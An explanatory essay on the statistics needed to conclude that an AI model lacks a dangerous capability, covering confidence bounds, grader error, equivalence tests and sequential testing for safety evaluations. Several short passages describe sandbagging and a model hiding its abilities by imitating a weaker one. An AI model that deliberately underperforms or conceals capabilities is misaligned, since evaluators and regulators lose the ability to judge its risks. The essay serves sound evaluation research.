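# Statistical confidence needed to conclude that an AI model lacks a capability

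## What is being claimed when a model is said to lack a capability?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model fails these tests, the company usually concludes that it lacks the capability, and uses that conclusion to help decide whether to sell the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. The conclusion is an inference from a sample. Testers observe a limited number of failures under particular conditions, then judge what the model would do with other users and over many more attempts. They can use probability theory to calculate how strongly a given number of failures supports that judgment. Whether the tests were done well is a separate question, as is how sure a regulator should be before allowing a release, which resembles the question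 courts address with standards of proof.

Suppose a developer asks its model to find the flaw in a piece of server software and write code that exploits it. The model tries 100 times, starting fresh each time, and always fails. The developer writes that the model cannot do the task. A *trial* is one independent attempt at a task, which testers score as success or failure. The *success rate* is the long-run share of trials that would succeed if testers repeated the same procedure indefinitely. The developer's claim is about the success rate, which is still unknown after 0 successes in 100 trials.

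### Three meanings of "cannot"

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, criticizes researchers for building a field around testing capabilities without asking what it means for a model to have one. Claims that a model lacks a capability have the same problem. The developer's sentence could mean that the success rate was low under this test, with these prompts, tools and scoring rules. It could mean that the rate would be low under any test a competent user could devise. Or it could mean that the rate is exactly zero, so the model would never succeed however often anyone tried.

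The 100 failures are most directly evidence about the model's success rate under this test. If the model succeeded in 10% of trials, the probability of 100 straight failures would be 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. If it succeeded in 1% of trials, the probability would be 37%. The developer can therefore reject a 10% success rate but not a 1% rate. The conventional upper limit after 100 straight failures is about 3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate depends on the model, the method of drawing out the behavior, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling procedure together, so a different scoring rule can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

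A claim about any competent user goes well beyond that. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task) and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns policymakers that results vary substantially with all of these and with the user's expertise. If the developer in the example used one hasty prompt, another 10,000 trials with it would measure that prompt's success rate very precisely, but would add almost nothing about what a specialist could get from the model after a week's work.

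No finite number of failures can prove that a model's success rate is exactly zero. However many trials the developer runs, some success rate above zero would make an unbroken run of failures almost certain. For example, a model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of failing 100 trials in a row, and a model with a rate of 1 in 100 million has the same chance of failing a million in a row. A language model's true success rate is often above zero, because the model picks each word at random, with weighted odds that give every word in its vocabulary some chance unless the settings cut off the unlikely ones. When people do know that a rate is exactly zero, they know it from how the system is built. For example, a model with no network connection cannot send an email.

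For practical purposes, "absent" has to mean "rare enough". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes reasoning ability, counts a task as impossible for the model below a tiny success probability and as reliably solved above a higher one. Tasks in between belong to neither group. Testing for absence requires choosing a *threshold rate*, the success rate below which a capability is treated as absent for a given decision. It depends on the consequences of a success and how many attempts people will make. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 makes a model useless for office work, but if the task is writing a working attack, people who can run the model a million times and check the results automatically will get about 1,000 working attacks.

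Developers often leave unclear which meaning they intend. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." This reports only what the company saw, but a reader deciding whether the model is safe to release will probably take it as a claim about what any capable attacker could achieve. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was more forthcoming about biology. It judged that the model fell short of replacing the rare experts on whom the development of new weapons depends, and added that it held this judgment "with some uncertainty", though it did not say how much.

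### Why presence is easier to show than absence

One genuine success shows that a model's success rate is above zero. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on what the model can do. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single failure does not show that the model lacks the capability, because the failure may come from chance in how the model generated its answer, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answer.

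A success can also be misleading. The scoring may be wrong, or the model may have found the answer somewhere, so testers try to reproduce surprising results. A model that knows nothing can succeed by guessing, which works about a quarter of the time on multiple-choice questions with four options. Even a real success shows that the model has the capability only under the conditions of the test, and perhaps only at a low rate.

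In spring 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the model took over the first, a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. This showed that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them. The simulation had no active defenders, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. The model never completed the second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment. The institute declined to infer inability from this, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts and had hardly been tested on the industrial ones. By May the institute had received a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower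 in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This does not prove that the April version had the ability, since the model had changed. But a claim in April that "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have been wrong about the product of that name within weeks.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, conclude from this asymmetry that evaluations cannot set upper limits on capability, and that more thorough testing of the present kind will not change that. They argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance, and that further training, better software around the model or a new way of interacting with it could let it succeed where it had failed. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, exploited 5% of the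 flaws of one type in a hacking benchmark, then all of them once other researchers gave it better tools and several attempts.

The strength of the objection depends on what "cannot" means. It does not affect the narrow claim, because 100 independent failures do limit the success rate under the procedure that produced them. It is strong against the claim about any competent user, though Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception. To assess misuse by people, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at getting results from the model, which may be possible if the testers can fine-tune it and the attackers cannot. This is easier when the attackers are amateurs than when they are the intelligence services of a large state. The exception does not apply when the worry is a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

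Kaur's analysis also suggests that failure on an ordinary benchmark is almost no evidence that a model would fail under every form of elicitation, because a capable model would probably have failed the benchmark too. A more thorough search gives stronger evidence. In Kaur's illustrative example, an expert testing campaign would detect the capability in 90% of models that have it and wrongly report it in 10% of models that lack it. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model has the capability fall by a factor of nine. Failure to elicit a capability can therefore be real evidence that it is absent, provided that testers know how often their method detects it in models that have it, which they seldom do.

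A model may hide what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues mathematically that no evaluator who looks only at behavior can distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly. If this is right, anyone who infers from behavior that a model lacks a capability is assuming that the model is cooperating. Exact imitation is hard, and a real model might well make a mistake that reveals the capability, but running more trials would not by itself remove the assumption.

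### The inability argument

A developer who wants to rely on a model's lack of a capability has to connect test scores to a conclusion about safety. Engineers in other fields do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AI and called the simplest version an "inability argument", which claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. This argument does not rely on safeguards. A claim that monitoring would stop the model, or that the model is able to do harm but would refuse, is a different argument and needs different evidence.

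*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents a safety case template for hacking risks. The developer starts from the claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down in stages.

1. It lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technically minded non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model too weak for those is very likely too weak for harder ones.
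2. It turns each risk model into proxy tasks, which are safe, gradable stand-ins for the real crime. In the template these are "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. The pass mark comes from how well people at different levels of skill perform. In the example, the model must not lift the non-expert to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity.
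3. It chooses how to run the tasks: the model alone, the model with some human oversight, or people working with the model's help.
4. It runs them and reports the scores, with evidence that the testers made no material errors and that they drew out the model's abilities as fully as the risk model requires. The evidence has to cover both lack of effort by the testers and *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.

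This structure builds from a claim that anyone can check, such as that the model scored no higher than an apprentice on a certain set of exercises, to the claim that the model cannot help attackers. The steps in between add the assumptions that the list of risks is complete, that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the setups cover the ways attackers would work, that the scores are right, and that elicitation was adequate. If a developer were 90% sure of each of these five assumptions, and they were independent, it could be only 59% sure that all of them hold. Goemans and colleagues treat every claim in the template as either true or false and leave assigning probabilities to later work.

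*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) separates direct inability arguments, which rest on tests of the dangerous act itself, from indirect ones, which rest on evidence that the model lacks a skill the act requires. An indirect argument might be that a model cannot run a long campaign of deception because it cannot plan. Indirect tests are often cheaper and safer to run, but the argument fails if there is a way to do the act without the skill.

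The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* describes the template as a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but warns that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the level at which a system would count as dangerous. When scores are far below that level, the exercises would have to be badly unrepresentative for the conclusion to be wrong, but when scores are just below it, a small error in the exercises, the threshold or the assumption that the model was trying is enough.

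A count of failures doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding. When the institute ran Claude Opus 4.6 on its simulated corporate network, the model did not finish in any of its ten runs, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. A model that stalled at the first step every time would also have scored 0 out of 10. Clymer and colleagues therefore advise developers to test easier versions of a task as well, and to show a margin of safety between what the model manages and what would be dangerous.

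### Errors, beliefs and burdens

A test for the absence of a capability can make two kinds of error. A *false clearance* is a conclusion that the capability is absent when the model's success rate is at or above the threshold rate. A *false alarm* is a failure to clear a model whose success rate is below the threshold rate. Suppose the developer sets the threshold rate at 1% and clears any model that fails all 100 trials. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% will be falsely cleared 37% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.2% should be cleared, but 18% of the time it will succeed at least once and cause a false alarm. If the developer requires more failures, false clearances become rarer and false alarms more common.

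These percentages describe how often the test errs, not the probability that this particular model has the capability, which also depends on what was known beforehand. The *prior probability* of a claim is the probability someone gives it before seeing the evidence, and the *posterior probability* is the one they give it afterwards. An analyst might consider only two success rates, 1% and practically zero, and think them equally likely. After 100 failures, this analyst's posterior probability for the 1% rate is 27%. A second analyst could reason just as correctly from the same test and end at 77%, having begun 90% sure that the capability was present, perhaps because similar models have it.

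Someone must then decide, and ideas from law help describe the rules for deciding. The *burden of proof* is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and the party that carries it loses when the evidence is insufficient. The *standard of proof* is how strongly the decision-maker must be persuaded. American civil courts, for example, usually require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, and for some issues they require clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard. The analyst who began at 50% and ended at 27% now thinks the capability is 73% likely to be absent. On that estimate, the developer wins if it has to show that absence is more likely than not, but loses if it has to show absence to near certainty. If the regulator instead has to show that presence is more likely than not, the developer wins, and would have won without running the test because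 the analyst's initial 50% doesn't meet that standard.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers of high-risk systems publish and justify every assumption behind their evaluations, and that development stop unless outside experts judge the assumptions very likely to hold. In legal terms, this puts the burden of proof on the developer and sets a high standard of proof.

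A *rebuttable presumption* is a legal assumption that holds until the party it disadvantages produces enough evidence against it. A law might presume that every model above a certain size can carry out a given kind of attack. To rebut this, the developer would have to present the model's failed trials and a record of how it tried to elicit the capability. A law might instead presume that a model lacks the capability once it has failed an approved test. The regulator would then have to produce evidence that the model has the capability, and a single reproduced success might be enough.

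## What do zero successes, or a few, show about the true success rate?

The upper limit of about 3% after 100 straight failures comes from a short calculation. Let p be the model's unknown success rate. Each trial then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the rate at which an unbroken run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

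(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 100 trials, testers can reject only true success rates above 2.95%, because at those rates the chance of 100 failures would be below 5%. This 2.95% figure is an *upper confidence bound*, which is computed so that, over repeated tests, it falls below the true success rate no more than a stated percentage of the time, here 5%.

| Trials, all failures | Upper 95% bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
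|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last column is a shortcut. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" for samples above 30 to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. The shortcut always gives a slightly higher value of p than the exact equation. For a 1% error rate, the 3 becomes 4.6.

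*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits a medical example that Hanley and Lippman-Hand used in 1983 to illustrate the rule. Suppose that the contrast agent radiologists normally use causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and that a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would still have a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent was safer.

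Many AI tests are smaller than that. The UK AI Security Institute's ten failed runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated corporate network leave an upper bound of 25.9% on its success rate. A model able to take over the network in a quarter of its attempts would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. Short tasks with automatic scoring allow much larger samples. Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts for testing whether models produce harmful output. A model that produced no harmful output would have an upper bound of 0.57%, which excludes a rate of 1% but not one of 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the requirement in the last row of the table, which applies to a program that detects AI-written text. To show that the program wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 human documents, auditors would have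 to run it on 2,995 of them without a false alert.

### When the model succeeds once or twice

One success does not ruin a test for absence, since the threshold rate is above zero. The calculation only needs another term. The tester now looks for the rate at which one success *or fewer* would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The first term is the probability of no success, and the second is the probability of exactly one, which could fall on any of the n trials. The tester adds another term for each further success. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because it uses the true probability of each count instead of an approximation. In 100 trials, the upper bound is 2.95% with no successes, 4.66% with one and 6.16% with two.

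To exclude a success rate of 1%, a tester therefore needs 299 trials with no success, 473 with one, or 628 with two. These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of trials before starting, because someone who keeps testing until the count looks good will be wrong more often than the stated 5%.

A success also sets a lower bound on the true rate. If the true rate were below 0.05%, the chance of seeing any success in 100 trials would be under 5%. So one success in 100 is compatible with true rates from about 0.05% to almost 5%, and the test gives little reason to prefer the observed 1% to 0.5% or 3%.

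In a large enough sample, even a single success can be evidence that the rate is low. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful output, 1% and 0.5%, in a test of 520 prompts. The expected number of harmful outputs is about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower rate. Getting exactly one is about seven times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher rate, and getting none is about fourteen times as likely.

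Statistical software may give different figures, because many programs print a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When nothing has succeeded, the lower end is zero and cannot be too high, so the "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. For 100 failures, its upper end is 3.62%, compared with a one-sided 95% limit of 2.95%. Both figures are valid, but a developer and a regulator who use different conventions could disagree about whether the same test passed.

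### Why ordinary error bars fail near zero

Researchers who put error bars on AI test scores mostly rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Their error bars extend about two standard errors on either side of the observed success rate. The standard error is the square root of r × (1 − r) / n, where r is the observed rate and n is the number of attempts.

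If nothing succeeded, r is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval would mean that ten failures prove the model could never succeed. The formula uses the variation in the sample to estimate how much results vary, and a sample of only failures has no variation. The medical paper *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the common approximate methods do not work when a study finds no adverse events, and that studies often leave the interval out.

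The formula is also inaccurate with a few successes. One success in 100 trials gives an interval from −0.95% to 2.95%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is too low. The exact two-sided interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. A tester using the ordinary formula would reject a true rate of 4%, although about 9% of such tests would produce at most one success at that rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to measure how often intervals computed by several methods contain the true success rate. This share is a method's *coverage*, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval. They drew 100 true rates at random, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all, and then computed each method's intervals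 from the results.

Intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate less often than stated, especially in the smaller tests. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that draws repeated samples from the test's own results, had the same problem. It is also uninformative when every attempt failed, because every sample then contains only failures. Two methods stayed close to their stated coverage at all four test sizes: the Wilson interval, a better approximation from 1927, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least the stated coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson and Bayesian intervals instead.

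The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over success rates from 0% to 100%, and only about one in a hundred of the simulated models would have had a rate below 1%. Bowyer and colleagues also ran versions with other rates, but none concentrated on rates that low. The ordinary interval does far worse when successes are rare. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of failing all 100 trials, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 0% and misses the true rate. The interval's coverage is therefore about 63%.

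Despite the advice to prefer it, Wilson's interval can give too low an upper bound when the aim is to show that a model lacks a capability. With 100 failures in 100 trials, the one-sided Wilson upper bound is 2.63%, below the exact bound of 2.95%. But a model with a true success rate of 2.7% would fail all 100 trials 6.5% of the time, so a tester using Wilson's bound would wrongly rule out that rate more often than the intended 5%. Someone comparing two models' average scores may reasonably accept small errors in either direction for a narrower interval, but a regulator who has set a limit on false clearances should use the exact bound.

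### What "95% confidence" means

A developer whose model has failed all 299 trials can say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below 1%. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. Many readers will misread it as a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 1%, or even as evidence that the capability is absent.

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, each with a true success rate of exactly 1%, and certifies any that fail 299 trials in a row as "below 1%, with 95% confidence". About 50 will be certified by luck, and all of those certificates will be wrong. If the regulator tests 1,000 models that practically never succeed, nearly all will correctly receive the same certificate. How much to trust a certificate therefore depends on how common each kind of model is, which the test doesn't measure.

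Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list this misreading as a common error. A computed interval either contains the true value or does not. The 95% refers to the share of intervals that would contain it over very many studies, if all the assumptions were correct. Morey and colleagues, in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the mistake the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" and say it comes from confusing what people know before they see the data with what they know afterwards. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that studies have found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population they examined, including people with long experience and substantial education.

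Turning the result into a probability requires a prior, and the choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no successes. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues based their prior on the known risk of the old agent. They were then 95% sure that the new agent's risk was below 0.11%, whereas the rule of three had given an upper limit of 1.8%.

The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, and using it as one can mislead. Smith, one of the three authors, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening program. Hers was the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives, so the rule of three gave an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 on the false-positive rate. With that bound, her parents would have calculated a probability of about 2% that she had the disorder. The authors' best estimate of the false-positive rate,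 1 in 14,000, gave about 5%, so the supposedly cautious figure would have understated the risk. Similarly, a regulator who multiplies a 1% bound by 10,000 expected attempts gets 100 successes, which is a high-end figure and should not be used as a forecast in a budget or cost-benefit calculation.

### Independence, a constant rate and correct scoring

All these figures assume independent trials, a constant success rate and correct scoring. Trials are often not independent when testers reuse a few prompts or closely related tasks, and 299 of them may then provide no more information than a much smaller number of independent trials.

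The rate changes if testers improve their prompts halfway through or the company updates the model, and the early failures then describe a procedure no longer in use. The rate also differs from task to task. If the tests are independent, the bound still holds for the *average* rate over the tested tasks despite these differences between tasks. But that average can be low even when the model is good at one of the tasks. Suppose a model can never do 99 of 100 hacking tasks and does the last one half the time. Its average rate is 0.5%, and if testers try each task once, it has a 50% chance of failing them all. If it does, the testers would correctly report an average below 2.95%, though an attacker who cared about that one task would need only a couple of attempts.

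Scoring errors are common enough to matter. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems scored by automatic tests, but gave up on it partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* describes a benchmark that asks AI agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on it with different supporting software, especially after people rescored some answers by hand, and the Princeton team then declared the benchmark solved.

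*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the effect of such errors. Let s be the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of real successes that it accepts, and let c be its *specificity*, the share of real failures that it rejects. Then:

reported success rate = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

If the grader never accepts a failure, c is 1 and the reported rate is s × p. Suppose the grader also accepts only half of the real successes, and reports no successes in 299 trials. The test then shows that half the true success rate is below 1%, so the bound on the true rate is 2%. To lower the bound to 1%, the testers would need 598 trials.

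Some graders miss much more than half of successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI judge monitoring a customer-facing transaction system caught only about a fifth of defect patterns. If a grader caught only a fifth of successes, 299 reported failures would leave a bound of 5% on the true success rate. This is only an illustration, because the paper's figure counts defect patterns, not individual errors. The paper also concludes that without independent human data, a reported rate of zero cannot bound the true rate at all. If nobody knows the grader's sensitivity, it could be zero, and then even a model that always succeeded would score zero.

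Testers can estimate sensitivity by giving the grader answers whose correct scores they already know, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The paper uses the results to correct the reported rate, but if there are zero successes and the grader never accepts a failure, the corrected rate is still zero, whatever the sensitivity. Testers therefore have to divide the upper bound by the sensitivity, which they know only approximately. If the grader accepts all of 20 known successes, applying the zero-success formula to its misses gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the share of successes it misses. Dividing a 1% bound on the success rate by the remaining 86.1% raises it to about 1.2%. This result relies on two bounds that can each fail 5% of the time, so the combined error rate could be as high as 10%.

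Graders can also cause false alarms by accepting failures. A grader that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would report about three successes in 299 trials of a model that never succeeds. People can catch these mistakes with little work by checking every reported success. Missed successes are harder to find because they are mixed in with hundreds of real failures. If three of 299 reported failures were really successes, a reviewer who reread 50 of the 299 at random would have a 58% chance of missing all three. Testing the grader on known successes is more efficient, but a model that seems unable to do the task cannot supply them, so testers have to get them from human experts or a more capable model.

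## How should a test for absence be designed, and when may it stop?

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that testers keep unless their data would be very surprising if it were true. Scarce data favor whoever benefits from that claim, so the null hypothesis in a test for absence should be that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold rate. A developer who has run too few trials then cannot reject the null hypothesis and clear the model.

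The phrase "no statistically significant capability was found" usually comes from the reverse test, which starts by assuming that the capability is absent. Suppose testers give a model 20 virology questions, each with four options, to see whether it does better than guessing. By the usual 5% convention, it needs 9 right answers. A model that knows enough to answer 40% of such questions will fall short about 60% of the time. If the testers ask only 4 questions, it needs all 4 right and will fall short 97% of the time. A developer who wants to report no significant capability can therefore get that result by testing less. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a guide for biologists, complains that many researchers mistakenly treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

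### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

The standard way to test for absence in other fields is an *equivalence test*. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and try to reject the claim that the real effect is at least that large. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the common version, which tests for an effect in each direction. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used it to check whether the software around a model changes its scores on safety benchmarks, with 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence. The overall effect of one piece of software, ReAct, was statistically significant but too small to matter.

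For dangerous capabilities only one direction matters, because a model that is less capable than expected poses no extra danger. The one-sided version is a *non-inferiority test*. Drug companies use it when giving patients a placebo would be unethical, and the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than an existing one by at least a margin the company fixes in advance. To reject it, the company must show that the upper confidence bound on the shortfall is below that margin. It must also explain why the trial could have detected a difference, because two drugs will look equally good if neither worked. Testers of AI models have the same problem, since a model's failures are weak evidence that it lacks a capability if a capable model would have failed too.

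In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority reversed the burden of proof in its test for pesticides. Its 2013 guidance treated a pesticide as low-risk if a field study found no significant effect on honeybee colonies, provided that the study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% loss of bees. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that none of 63 studies of one class of insecticides was large enough. Under the new guidance, the company must show that the loss is below 10%, with a 20% chance of passing a pesticide that causes a 10% loss. If tests of AI models allowed a 20% chance of error instead of 5%, the number of straight failures needed to exclude a 1% success rate would drop from 299 to 161.

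Some risk assessors objected that harmless pesticides would often fail the test. They proposed measuring the loss from the low end of the plausible range for untreated colonies instead of from the average, which in effect relaxed the standard. More pesticides passed in their simulations, but Wintermantel and colleagues found that the new test had the same trade-off between failing harmless pesticides and passing harmful ones, and that it no longer caught harmful ones reliably. Wintermantel and colleagues recommend using more test sites, and starting with colonies of similar size in both groups to reduce noise.

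### The cost of strictness

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026 workshop) applies the one-sided test to AI. It derives exact tests of the claim that a model's success rate is at or above a threshold, along with *power curves*. A test's *power* is the probability that it clears a model whose true success rate is below the threshold, and the curve shows how this probability depends on the true rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities relied on tests too weak to support the policy claims attached to them.

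The simplest test, which allows no successes in 299 trials, has low power. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once and causing a false alarm. Testers can reduce this risk by running more trials and allowing a few successes. Each rule in the table below clears a model with a true success rate of 1% no more than 5% of the time.

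| Trials | Successes allowed | False alarms at a true rate of 0.1% | False alarms at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 26% | 78% |
| 473 | 1 | 8% | 68% |
| 628 | 2 | 3% | 61% |
| 773 | 3 | 1% | 54% |
| 1,950 | 12 | almost none | 18% |

Doubling the number of trials nearly eliminates false alarms for the 0.1% model. It helps much less for the 0.5% model, because a model at half the threshold rate produces results similar to those of a model at the threshold. A developer who expects its model to be just under the threshold needs to run thousands of trials or accept that the model will probably fail the test.

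### Stopping early

Testers who fix the number of trials in advance often go on after the answer is clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose using the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The tester picks two success rates, here the 1% threshold and a comfortably low 0.1%, and keeps track of a *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 1%, divided by their probability if it is 0.1%. Each trial multiplies the ratio, so it is easier to add up logarithms:

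- a success adds ln(0.01/0.001) = ln 10 = 2.303 to the score
- a failure adds ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.00905

For error rates of 5% in both directions, Wald's limits are ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.944 above and below zero. The tester clears the model when the score falls to −2.944, refuses to clear it when the score rises to 2.944, and otherwise runs another trial. Each failure lowers the score by 0.00905, so a model that never succeeds is cleared after 326 trials (2.944/0.00905, rounded up). One success cancels about 254 failures, so a model that succeeds once needs 580 failures to be cleared. If it succeeds twice in the first 185 trials, the test ends without clearance.

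When a model's true rate is 0.1%, a test that can stop early needs about 415 trials on average. The smallest fixed-length test that keeps both error rates within 5% needs 628, so stopping early saves about a third of the trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that tests need up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

Wald's limits are approximate. In this example, the real rate of false clearance is about 5.1%, and the rate of false alarms is about 2.3%. The test also doesn't guarantee error rates for models whose true rates fall between the two chosen ones. A model with a true rate of 0.4% takes about 500 trials on average and passes about half the time. Moving the lower rate closer to the threshold makes the test longer, because each failure is then weaker evidence. It takes 255 straight failures to make a rate of 0.1% ten times more likely relative to 1%,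 and Kaur calculates that it takes 458 to do the same for 0.5%.

### Looking repeatedly at an ordinary test

An ordinary test keeps its stated error rate only if the tester decides the number of trials beforehand. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials, sees a success and extends the test to 473. After another success it extends the test to 628, and then to 773, hoping each time to meet the rule in the table for that number of trials. Each rule alone would clear a model with a 1% success rate at most 5% of the time. A developer who stops at the first rule the model satisfies will clear it almost 11% of the time, because the model has four chances to pass. If the developer could keep extending the test without limit, it would be certain to clear the model eventually.

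In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this practice back to the 1940s. They think disapproval has achieved little, and that researchers should have methods that let them check their results whenever they like.

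*Anytime-valid* methods can be understood as betting. An auditor who doubts that a model's success rate is at least 1% starts with $1 and bets against that claim on every trial. Each failure multiplies the auditor's money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%, and each success cuts it to a tenth. If the rate is exactly 1%, the bets are fair, since 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor plays. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every trial, stop once it reaches $20, and conclude that the rate is below 1%. If the rate is actually 1% or more, the chance of wrongly reaching that conclusion is at most 5%.

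The balance is the inverse of Wald's likelihood ratio, and $20 corresponds to a threshold of ln 20 instead of ln 19. If the model fails every trial, the balance reaches $20 after 332 trials. That is 33 more than the fixed test needs, but the developer can stop at any time, which seems worth the extra trials for a developer who would be tempted to check the results early anyway.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to auditors who also choose each test case based on earlier results. These auditors look for groups of inputs on which a system performs badly, and sometimes reach a conclusion after 20 observations. But auditors who seek out hard cases cannot draw conclusions about average performance. A system that passes such an audit may also still have a weakness, unless the auditor's strategy is good enough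 to find any that exists.

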